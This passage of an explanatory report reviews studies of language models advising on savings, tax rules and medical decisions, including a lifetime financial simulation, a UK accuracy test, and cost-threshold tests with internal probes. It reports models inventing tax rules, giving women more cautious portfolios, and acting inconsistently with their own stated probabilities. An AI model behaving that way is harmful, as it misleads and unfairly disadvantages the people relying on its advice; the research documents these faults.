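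Neither test can show that a model's preference is correct. To test that, researchers would have to record the model's balanced-evidence scores for a wide range of companies, including small and struggling ones, and compare them with later returns. If the scores contain real information, shares with higher scores should earn more than others of similar risk, even after counting the companies that fail. The test would have to last through at least one slump in technology shares, because while those shares are rising, an uninformed preference for them would do as well as one based on real information.

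## A simulated lifetime of following a model's financial advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used simulation to estimate how much money a person would have after following a model's advice for forty years, and whether she would have done better without it. They asked ordinary people to write questions about money, gave the questions to a model, and simulated lives in which people followed its advice every year. Testing a single recommendation can reveal a preference for technology companies or too much reliance on one questionnaire answer, but it can't measure these lifetime effects.

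The March 2026 version of the study covers GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a July version adds the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The three models gave similar advice. The main results, which are for GPT-5.2, are the strongest evidence so far that a model's advice could leave ordinary savers better off.

### Spreading money over a lifetime

Life cycle theory treats saving as a way to move money from years when a person has plenty to years when she has less. With the square-root function from the insurance example, spending $60,000 one year and $20,000 the next gives a utility of 245 + 141 = 386. Spending $40,000 in both years gives 200 + 200 = 400. So she should save while she earns, keep a reserve in case she loses her job, and spend her savings in retirement.

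Economists write the utility of a lifetime's spending as

U = u(c₁) + βu(c₂) + β²u(c₃) + …, where u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are her spending in each year. The discount factor β, usually a little below 1, is the weight she gives to next year's utility compared with this year's. A sharp fall in spending hurts her more when her risk aversion γ is higher. A γ of 0.5 gives the square-root function, apart from a constant multiplier.

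The theory also explains why people should usually hold a smaller share of their savings in stocks as they get older. Suppose a woman wants 40% of her total wealth in stocks, counting her future wages as a fairly safe part of that wealth. At 30, she has $50,000 in savings and future wages worth $950,000. Her target is $400,000 in stocks, so she puts all her savings into them. At 60, she has $800,000 in savings and only $200,000 in wages to come. Her target is still $400,000, which is now half her savings.

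### Prompts from a thousand people

Choukhmane and colleagues recruited 1,000 US adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept 952 of them after quality checks. Each person wrote three prompts for a model, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. Only 34% of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* quotes a typical question: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?"

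The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each simulated year has the same steps:

- A computer picks prompts at random from those written by people of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any figures in them with the simulated person's own.
- GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
- A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
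- The computer draws the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, and the results become the starting point for the next year.

In the published example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved. Her prompt asks how to go out more without sacrificing her savings. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, investing 15–25% of her pay, and moving $300–600 a month into a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for cash and bonds.

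The $5,400 looks like a mistake. It equals twelve payments of $450, the middle of the range for the fun account, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have counted as savings the money that GPT-5.2's advice set aside for fun. This makes her saving rate 29% instead of 20%. If such mistakes were common, they would exaggerate how much the advice leads people to save. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to give the amounts itself, the spending and investment patterns over a lifetime were very similar.

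### Compared with what people do now

The table compares the respondents' own finances with two ways of following the advice. In the first, each respondent follows it once, starting from their current position. In the second, simulated people follow it every year from age 22.

| | Respondents now | Advice followed once | Advice followed every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who own stocks | about two-thirds | 5–10 points higher | over 99% |
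| Average proportion of savings in stocks | about 30% | about 5 points higher | about 65% |
| People with less than $10,000 in savings | over 20% in every age group | lower in every age group | almost none from age 30 |

The March version by Choukhmane and colleagues gives the figure of over 99%, and the July version describes participation as near-universal. The proportion in stocks falls after about age 45, as it should under the theory, whereas among the respondents it was flat or rising until 55. Nearly all the stock holdings are in diversified funds. Many simulated people also own some individual stocks, gold or cryptocurrency by retirement, but those who do keep only 2–3% of their savings in each.

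Part of the improvement comes from the set-up. The simulated people follow the advice every year for decades, and they can't borrow, so none of them carries the debts that many respondents wrote about. Following the advice once is a fairer comparison because it starts from people's real finances. It still shows a gain, but a much smaller one, since one year of saving can't make up for decades of saving little.

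The advice also depended on more than one fact about the client, unlike the portfolios in which Ross and Lo found heuristic collapse, and it changed in sensible ways. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2's recommended saving rate was about 10 percentage points lower. When it mentioned inflation or a possible recession, the rate was about 4 points higher and the proportion in stocks 2 points lower.

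Whether 65% in stocks is cautious or aggressive depends on the comparison. King's College London reports that most models were more cautious than professional advisers, and that this extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. Choukhmane and colleagues compare the advice with what people choose for themselves. A model's advice can be too cautious by a professional's standard and still improve on what most savers would choose.

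### Losing a job

The advice was much worse after a simulated job loss. Income fell by roughly half, and the spending that GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar percentage, even though most people had built up savings by then. Under the best plan according to life cycle theory, people draw on their savings, so their spending barely falls.

Suppose a 40-year-old takes home $60,000, spends $48,000 and has $100,000 in savings. She loses her job, and her income for the year falls to $30,000. If she halves her spending, she adds $6,000 to her savings. If she instead spends $45,000, she has to withdraw $15,000 and ends the year with $21,000 less than if she had halved her spending. She could make up the difference by spending $840 a year less until she retires at 65. The table ignores interest and assumes that she soon finds a job at her old salary.

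| | Halve spending | Use savings |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year without work | $24,000 | $45,000 |
| Savings at the end of that year | $106,000 | $85,000 |
| Spending in each of the next 25 years | $48,000 | $47,160 |

With the square-root function, halving her spending lowers her utility by 64 units. Using her savings lowers it by 55 units, 7 in the first year and 48 over the next 25 years. The difference is small because the function has a γ of 0.5, which means she hardly minds risk. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that a γ of 5.3 best fits GPT-5.2's advice on saving and investing. At that value, with every year weighted equally, halving her spending lowers her utility about eight times as much as using her savings. The job-loss advice therefore conflicts with the caution in the rest of the model's advice.

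An unemployed person may not find work within a year, which justifies some caution, but the theoretical plan already allows for long spells without work and lower pay afterwards. GPT-5.2 recommended almost the same cuts when the researchers added each person's savings and other financial details to the prompts, so missing information doesn't explain the advice. A user who links her bank account to a chatbot may therefore get the same bad advice. Real households cut their spending in a similar way after losing a job, so following the model would not improve on what people in this situation already do.

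### Retirement and rebalancing

Many financial planners suggest that retirees withdraw about 4% of their savings a year so that the money lasts. More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4%, which is $40,000 a year for a retiree with $1 million. Almost nobody withdraws so little under the theoretical plan.

To make the theory match this advice, Choukhmane and colleagues had to set β at 1.034, which means a person cares more about the future than the present. At that rate, a 35-year-old would give her utility at 65 about 2.7 times the weight of her utility today. Few people have such preferences. They suggest that high savings targets might make up for people's tendency to fall short of them, or that the advice might allow for leaving an inheritance, although the prompts rarely mentioned one. A practical defence of the 4% rule is that simulated people never live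 past 90, while a real retiree who might reach 100 has more reason to spend slowly.

GPT-5.2 also rarely advised people to rebalance, which means selling some of what has grown and buying what has lagged to restore the intended mix. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 30%. She then has $78,000 in stocks, or 66% of the total, and would have to sell $7,200 of them to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2 tended to discuss only where to put new savings, so the proportion in stocks moved almost one for one with the market. An earlier study of real households found about half as much drift. After a long rise in the market, a client who followed this advice would be taking more risk than she had chosen, at a time when a fall in stocks would cost her the most.

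The researchers then replaced the respondents' prompts with their own detailed prompt, which listed the person's age, income and account balances, stated what returns to expect, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning. With this prompt, spending fell less after job loss and recovered sooner, people spent more of their savings in retirement, and β dropped to a more normal 0.99. But the prompt also said the client did not care about wealth after death. That is a good reason to spend more in retirement, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the client's wishes rather than from better planning.

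Rebalancing did not improve even though the detailed prompt asked directly whether to move money between accounts, so better questions evidently can't correct every fault in the advice.

### Demand and supply

Two people can get different advice because they ask different questions or because the model answers the same question differently. Choukhmane and colleagues call the first cause demand and the second supply. To see how much the advice varied between groups, they repeated the simulation with prompts from one group at a time and kept every pay change, job loss and investment return the same.

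| Prompts written by | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.9 points less in stocks |
| People who missed at least one of five questions on financial literacy | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 4.3% less saved |

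In the March version, the differences are around 5% of wealth at retirement. They come entirely from the prompts and the model's answers, since the simulated people were otherwise identical.

To separate demand from supply for gender, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. They measured supply by comparing the model's advice on the same prompts under different labels, and demand by comparing its advice on men's and women's prompts under the same label.

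GPT-5.2 recommended 0.96 percentage points less in diversified stock funds in a given year when prompts were written by women rather than men, with the gender label held constant. The label "I am a woman" lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points, whoever wrote the prompt. About two-thirds of the total 1.50-point gap therefore came from what people wrote, and one-third from how the model responded to the stated gender. On a $50,000 portfolio, the label's effect amounts to $270 less in stock funds in a given year. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15 points, so both effects are clearly real, but the exact split is uncertain.

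Vereckey's article applies the same split to the gap in wealth, but the split holds only for the recommended proportion in diversified stock funds. The label made no difference to holdings of individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency, and neither the label nor the writer's gender had a clear effect on saving rates. The experiment tested only an explicit statement of gender. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may pick up many other signs of a user's gender and respond to them more or less strongly than to an explicit statement.

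Other models may have a similar bias. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Foltyn and Olsson, who tested 33 models on invented scenarios and found that they recommended women hold an average of 1.8 points less in stocks than men. Race labels had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's portfolio advice. Developers may have trained models more carefully to avoid treating people differently by race, but such training could miss subtler signs of race, such as names or dialect.

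Some differences in the advice given to men and women could be justified because, as Choukhmane points out in Vereckey's article, their life expectancy and income risk differ. But a longer life is hardly a reason to hold fewer stocks, and if the model is using gender to guess how much risk a client will accept, it should ask her instead, since many women want more risk than the average man does. A client who got a more cautious portfolio because of a guess about women in general couldn't know this unless the model told her.

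The model is also partly responsible for the demand effect. Women wrote more about debt and safe deposits, and men more about stocks and investment strategies. A good adviser would ask a client who wrote about debt and safe deposits whether they had considered stocks. The simulation allowed only one short reply, so it can't show how much a few follow-up questions would narrow the gap.

### A test of rules and figures

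A British test gives a much worse impression. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that 18 popular models made mistakes 57% of the time when answering 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software to financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots for clients. It serves more than 750 advice firms, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026).

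Mint reports that Saturn commissioned an experienced paraplanner, someone who researches and prepares advice for a financial adviser, to ask each model every question five times. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential.

The average pass rate for the 17 models still in use was 43%. It was 54% for the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% for the hardest, which combined several tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, had a pass rate of 61% overall and 33% on the hardest questions. The 99% error rate in the headline of CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда* (2026) applies only to some models on the complex questions.

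More than half of these failures, or about 32 of every 100 answers, were incomplete rather than plainly wrong. Randall reports that 37.1% of failures were incomplete in some general way and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and out-of-date ones for 2.3%, or about 5 of every 100 answers combined. The 57% failure rate also measures models against a checklist, not against human advisers, who might leave things out of a short answer too.

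Some of the mistakes were still serious. An answer about pensions could have exposed a saver to a tax charge of up to £17,500. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* describes a model that invented a rule letting graduates stop repaying their student loans if they moved abroad, when moving could raise their repayments. A Gemini model told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score.

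In *Can you trust AI?*, the British consumer organisation Which? reports errors like those Saturn found. Chatbots repeatedly got facts wrong, including the annual limit on payments into a tax-free savings account, and often missed that rules can differ between parts of the UK.

### How both results can be right

In one of Saturn's questions, a user asked which debts to pay first, and a free model recommended starting with the highest interest rate. This is sound general advice because it minimises the interest a borrower pays. But the answer didn't mention that unpaid rent or council tax, a local tax on homes, can have far worse consequences in Britain than credit card debt, and a tenant who followed the advice could lose her home.

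The simulation could not have detected this kind of error. GPT-5 Mini extracted only how much to spend, how much to save and which type of investment to buy. The simulation then calculated everyone's taxes correctly, whatever GPT-5.2 had said about them. If an answer recommended a sensible saving rate but invented a tax rule, the simulated client would benefit from the saving rate and be unaffected by the invented rule.

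Saturn's marking has the opposite weakness. An answer that persuaded someone with no savings to put aside 10% of her pay could improve her life considerably, but Saturn would fail it if it omitted a deadline. The two studies also cover different countries and mostly different models. Most importantly, the simulation compares advice with what people do now, and many of them save very little, whereas Saturn compares it with everything a qualified adviser would want to include.

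For a real client, both kinds of quality affect the same savings. Suppose a British saver puts away an extra £150 a month on a model's advice. After ten years she has £18,000 more, before any growth. If she then follows the model's mistaken advice about her pension and has to pay £17,500, she loses nearly all of that. The saving advice can help her even if it is only roughly right, but one wrong answer about a tax rule can undo years of saving. She should therefore check any rule, limit or deadline against an official source before she moves a large sum, even if the model's general plan is sensible.

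Better models make fewer of these errors, but not everyone uses them. In Saturn's test, paid models passed 51% of the time and free ones 37%. Choukhmane and colleagues, however, got sound general advice from GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, which they chose to resemble what most ChatGPT users get. People with little money and no adviser have the most to gain from that general advice, but they are also the most likely to rely on free models for the rules and the least able to afford a £17,500 mistake.

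## Weighing a missed disease against a false alarm

Advice about saving can help even if it is only roughly right, but such advice is less useful for many medical decisions, because a doctor must either treat a patient or not, often before knowing whether the patient has the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may come from a streptococcal infection. Antibiotics help if it does, but otherwise they only expose the patient to side effects.

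The doctor must turn a probability of disease, such as 30%, into a yes-or-no decision about whether to act. To do this she needs a treatment threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and that yes-or-no decision. The standard formula for it comes from the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

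### From four outcomes to one formula

There are four possible outcomes, each with its own utility:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Don't treat | U₃ | U₄ |

If p is the probability of disease, treating has an expected utility of pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and not treating has an expected utility of pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. At the threshold the two are equal, so

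p(U₁ − U₃) = (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂)

As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of treatment, meaning how much better off a sick patient is with it than without it. U₄ − U₂ is the harm, or how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had it. Solving for p gives

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

If benefit and harm are equal, the doctor should treat when the disease is more likely than not. If the treatment is safe and the disease dangerous, she should treat at a much lower probability.

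The same formula applies to deciding whether to flag a patient as high-risk. A miss is failing to flag someone who will become ill, and a false alarm is flagging someone who won't. The loss from a miss replaces the benefit in the formula, because a correct flag avoids that loss, and the loss from a false alarm replaces the harm. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%.

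The table shows the expected cost of each choice for a patient with a 30% risk.

| | Flag her | Don't flag her |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| A miss costs 1, a false alarm costs 20 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

The doctor should flag her in the first case but not in the second, although her health is the same in both. The same is true of every patient whose risk lies between 5% and 95%. A tester can therefore change how serious each error is said to be and see whether a model's answers change, without knowing who will become ill.

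Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula counts the same event twice if the treatment is meant to prevent the event that defines the disease. For a woman who has had a blood clot and may have another, the doctor needs a threshold for the risk of a second clot. This threshold is the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a blood thinner prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, it is 5%. Two women with the same 4% risk of a second clot could therefore both be right to make opposite choices about the drug.

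### Diabetes records with a price on each error

Liu and colleagues tested whether models change their answers when a missed disease becomes more or less serious relative to a false alarm. They used 768 records from the public Pima Indians Diabetes dataset. Each record gives eight measurements for a woman aged 21 or over, including her blood glucose and body mass index, and shows whether she developed diabetes within five years. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

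The prompt contained the patient's details, the costs of the two errors and an instruction to answer with one word, HIGH or LOW. The 11 cost ratios ranged from a miss being 20 times as costly as a false alarm to a twentieth as costly, and included equal costs. The cost sentence had three versions. The original used the technical terms "false negative" and "false positive" and explained them. The second described the two errors in everyday words, and the third stated how many times "more serious than an unnecessary alert" a missed diagnosis was.

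The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each word as well as the word it chose. This let them detect shifts in probability that were too small to change its answer.

### Reading risk from inside the model

A linear probe is a simple test of whether the list of numbers a model computes at each layer contains a particular piece of information. Liu and colleagues averaged the lists for women who later developed diabetes and, separately, for women who didn't. They then took the lists for women left out of both averages and checked which average each list was closer to, measured along the line between the two.

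The probe's AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who developed diabetes than to a randomly chosen woman who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe on the best layer of each model had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.83, about the same as standard statistical methods achieve on these records.

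A second probe predicted which error the prompt had described as worse. It scored a perfect 1 in the early layers, but this is weak evidence because the two kinds of prompt arrange their words differently. Stronger evidence is that the information was still present in the middle layers, where the probe for diabetes risk scored highest. In the largest Llama model, the second probe's score began to drop at about the layer where the model's own answer became readable. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the model combining the severity of the errors with the diabetes risk at that point, though whether it combined them correctly has to be judged from its answers.

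### The mirror test and the coherence test

A model should lean more towards HIGH when a miss is given more weight, and more towards LOW when a false alarm is. The mirror test checks for both shifts. In the main version, Liu and colleagues raised the weight of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, then repeated the test with the roles swapped. A model passed if its answers for most patients moved in the right direction both times. A model that only reacted to a bigger number would move the same way both times and fail.

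Each cell gives the percentage of patients for whom the model's answer moved in the right direction, first when a miss became more serious and then when a false alarm did.

| | Original wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 99.9 and 78.6 | 62.4 and 48.7 | 19.8 and 97.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 94.4 and 85.8 | 74.1 and 22.1 | 0.3 and 37.4 |
| Llama 8B | 88.7 and 6.4 | 93.6 and 15.1 | 77.9 and 17.8 |
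| Qwen 7B | 90.9 and 10.7 | 78.8 and 40.8 | 7.6 and 96.5 |

Only the two larger models passed, and only with the original wording. Llama 8B leaned towards HIGH whether the penalty for misses or for false alarms went up. When the penalty for misses went up, Qwen 32B moved in the right direction for 725 of the 768 patients under the original wording, but for only 2 under the third.

The count of 2 passes out of 12 depends partly on the ratios compared. When the researchers compared 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, five combinations met the same majority rule. Llama 70B passed with all three wordings, though with the second, only 50.8% of patients moved in the right direction when false alarms counted more. Qwen 7B also passed with the second wording, even though its average response when misses counted more was slightly in the wrong direction.

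A shift in the right direction may also be too small to change the answer. Llama 70B's best result roughly doubled the odds of HIGH, while the correct threshold fell from 33% to 5%. If the model had started with a 20% chance of answering HIGH for a patient, that shift would raise the chance to about 34%, and LOW would still be the more likely answer.

A model could pass the mirror test and still behave erratically at the ratios in between. The coherence test therefore checks whether each patient's results are in the right order across the five ratios on each side, separately. Five ratios make ten pairs, and the score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by ten (with an adjustment for ties). A single pair out of order gives 0.8. With the original wording, 78% of patients for Llama 70B and 85% for Qwen 32B had positive scores on both sides.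 In the other ten combinations, at most 38% did.

### A failure to combine

The models' errors lie in the choice itself, since the prompt stated the costs and the models could tell which women were at higher risk. A model that estimates a 30% risk and is told that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm still has to lower its threshold, and most of these combinations didn't do so reliably.

The models' internal states suggest one reason. If a model represented the costs properly, raising the cost of a miss and raising the cost of a false alarm should shift its internal state in opposite directions. In Llama 70B, 68–94% of the shift was the same in both cases. The internal state mostly encoded that a number had grown, and only weakly which error it applied to. So the models did represent which error was worse, but largely separately from how much worse it was.

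A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. In the two larger models, when the internal state for a patient shifted more with the costs, the result for that patient also tended to change more, with correlations of up to 0.73. In the smaller models, the correlation was negative. Liu and colleagues did not alter the internal state to see whether the answer changed, so they can't say what caused the errors.

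All four models date from 2024, and the records come from a single dataset. The most important limit is probably that the models gave one-word answers, since models did better on the STEER benchmark when they explained their reasoning.

### Models that reason before they answer

Khurram Yamin of Carnegie Mellon University has led several tests of newer models. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,248 versions of written emergency cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health. They asked how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care, then asked separately whether the patient should go to hospital. From the two sets of answers, they worked out which relative weights on a missed emergency and an unnecessary visit best explained the model's decisions. A model that sends patients to hospital whenever it puts the probability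 of an emergency above 10% acts as though a missed emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, because 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

The researchers then stated a cost ratio in the prompt and compared it with the ratio implied by the models' decisions. When they reasoned first, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratio when they answered without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. This is the best evidence that current models can do what most of Liu and colleagues' combinations failed to do.

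The method assumes that a model bases its decisions on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on diagnoses. If the stated probability includes everything the model has worked out about the patient, its decision should add no information about the true diagnosis. The decisions did add information, so the stated probabilities were incomplete, but only slightly for the strongest models.

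Stated costs had a less reliable effect on diagnosis than on emergency cases. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could also defer the decision. Their implied costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort.

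Small models released in 2026 still have much the same fault as the older ones when they answer immediately. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. Each model gave a probability and a decision in the same answer, and a quarter to a half of the decisions contradicted the stated probability. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to 5–8% for the three best models, but the weaker ones still made many errors.

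Telling the models how serious each error would be also distorted their probability estimates. In direct answers, the estimates moved by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond ordinary random variation. They should not have changed, because the harm of missing a disease does not affect how likely a patient is to have it.

Reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult exam questions that they could answer or skip. A right answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points. By the threshold formula, a model facing a 10-point penalty should answer only if it is at least 10 / 11, or 91%, confident. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models skipped almost no questions. At penalties of 10 or more, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2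 acted in line with its stated confidence only 12% of the time, and GPT-5-mini only 26%.

GPT-5-mini was also tested in the emergency study, where its decisions followed the stated severity of each error when it reasoned. So at least part of the difference probably comes from the task. Sending a patient home and sending her to hospital are both ordinary answers, whereas skipping a question means not answering at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. A medical model might have the same difficulty when the right response is to say that it can't decide.

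### When nobody states the costs

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health won't say how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm, so the model has to apply its own weighting. When Liu and colleagues left out the sentence specifying this weighting, all four models flagged most of the women who later developed diabetes, along with at least half of those who didn't.

| | Future cases flagged | Healthy women flagged |
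|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama 70B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama 8B | 88% | 51% |

Suppose these rates hold in a clinic that screens 1,000 women, 100 of whom will develop diabetes. Qwen 7B would catch 98 of those cases and raise 648 false alarms, while Llama 8B would catch 88 and raise 459. Choosing Qwen means accepting 189 more false alarms to catch 10 more cases, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who compared only the cases caught would prefer Qwen without realising that she had made this judgement.

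When the prompt stated no costs, the models did not treat both errors equally. Telling them that the errors were equally costly made all four lean more towards LOW. For Llama 70B, the odds of HIGH typically fell by about two-thirds.

Newer models also differ in their defaults. In the emergency study, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' choices implied a moderate to strong preference for avoiding misses, and that the strength of this preference changed with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that updated its model, or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, could therefore unintentionally change how many patients it sent to the emergency department.

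Asking a model how it weighs a missed disease against a false alarm by default doesn't reveal much. In the diagnosis study, the costs GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning explained only 24% of its decisions, while the costs inferred from those decisions explained 82%. With high reasoning effort, the figures were 58% and 75%.

Ideally, a model would detect that a cost was missing and request it. To test whether models can detect this, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail in half of their prompts. In one case, a university must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. The prompt states the cost of failing to help, but replaces the cost of unnecessary support with the fact that the support takes about 45 minutes. Models that answered directly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11–43% of prompts. After training on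 such examples, they did so in 85% to nearly 100%.

### Applying the formula outside the model

The formula is simple arithmetic, so a developer can take the probability from the model and let ordinary software make the decision. Wang and colleagues tried this on the exam questions. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. That is a large improvement, but skipping every question would have scored 0. The model gave its wrong answers too high a probability, so too many of them passed even the correct threshold.

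A simpler approach is to put the model's own estimate into the prompt before asking for a decision. In the diagnosis study, all of GPT-5's decisions at high reasoning effort then fit a single set of costs, up from 75%. But the models also became more willing to give a diagnosis instead of deferring. Adding the estimate was meant only to supply a probability, yet it changed the costs the models appeared to apply.

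Training can also help. Yamin and colleagues trained small models to keep their original probability and work through the costs, which brought the error rate of the best three below 2% on familiar types of problem. When a problem presented the costs in an unfamiliar way, some of the trained models did worse than they had before training, when they reasoned step by step.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead used penalties for wrong answers during training. The models became more or less cautious depending on the penalty, on medical questions as well as logic and mathematics. However, models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to many. A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably weigh a missed emergency differently, so for now each might need its own version of the model.

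## Ranking preventive care and dividing scarce treatment

A doctor can use the treatment threshold to decide whether to treat one patient for one disease, but not to decide what to do first when several treatments are worthwhile and she has time for only some of them. If she spends ten minutes on a patient's diet, she can't spend them on his blood pressure or on the next patient. A hospital that buys a scanner has less money for nurses, and a donated kidney can go to only one person. The opportunity cost of a choice is the best alternative given up, and it exists even when the doctor knows every relevant fact.

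Doctors have limited time for preventive care. Zhang, Rothberg and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care*, cite an estimate that a doctor would need seven hours a day to follow all the preventive guidelines. Of the 137 primary care doctors they surveyed at the Cleveland Clinic, only 15% agreed that a routine visit leaves enough time for a patient's preventive needs.

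### Years gained and minutes used

Suppose a doctor could discuss three things with a patient. The numbers are invented.

| | Life-years gained | Minutes needed | Life-years per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Blood pressure | 1.5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Smoking | 1.2 | 3 | 0.40 |

Diet and exercise rank first by life-years gained but last by life-years gained per minute of the doctor's time. If the doctor has ten minutes and starts with diet and exercise, the patient gains 2.0 years and no time is left. If she instead discusses smoking and then blood pressure, the patient gains 2.7 years in eight minutes.

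Ranking services by benefit per minute can also go wrong, because an unfinished discussion may achieve nothing. With five minutes, a doctor who starts with smoking gains 1.2 years and has two minutes left, too few for either of the other services. Discussing blood pressure alone would have gained 1.5 years. To be sure of the best result, she has to compare every combination that fits the time. That is easy with three services, but 13 services have 8,192 possible combinations, so software could help.

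The figures in the table also apply only if patients follow the advice. If only one in ten changes their diet, while half follow the advice on blood pressure and smoking, the average gains fall to 0.2 years for diet, 0.75 for blood pressure and 0.6 for smoking. Diet and exercise then come last on both rankings.

### Two patients and five spare minutes

Zhang and colleagues asked the doctors about two invented patients. One was a 50-year-old white woman with high blood pressure, high cholesterol, obesity and poorly controlled diabetes, who smoked and had a close relative with breast cancer. The other was a 45-year-old black man with a similar history but no diabetes, and a close relative with colorectal cancer. The doctors rated how likely they were to discuss each of 13 services with the woman and 12 with the man, both in a 40-minute first visit and in the five minutes left over from a 20-minute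 visit about a minor illness.

The researchers compared the answers with estimates of how much each service would lengthen the patient's life. For the woman, the three most beneficial were improving diet and exercise, controlling blood pressure, and losing weight, which would each add about two years. For the man, quitting smoking would add nearly five years and losing weight would add 2.5 years. In the short visit, most doctors put smoking and blood pressure among their top three priorities for both patients, and fewer than half were likely to mention diet, exercise or weight.

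In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to seven models from 2025. Each model answered as 137 different doctors, whose mix of ages, experience and other characteristics matched that of the original group. The instructions set the date as May 2017 and required the models to follow the guidelines of that time.

The models ranked the services much as the doctors had, with an average correlation of 0.83. They matched the doctors' pattern in 94% of cases where at least three-quarters or at most a quarter of the doctors were likely to discuss a service, but in only 21% of cases where the doctors were more divided.

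In the short visits, the divided cases included diet and exercise for both patients and weight loss for the man. On average, 38% of the doctors were likely to discuss these services, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated doctors. The table gives the percentages for three of the services.

| | Diet (woman) | Exercise (woman) | Weight loss (man) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 28 | 33 |
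| o4-mini | 21 | 16 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 7 | 15 |
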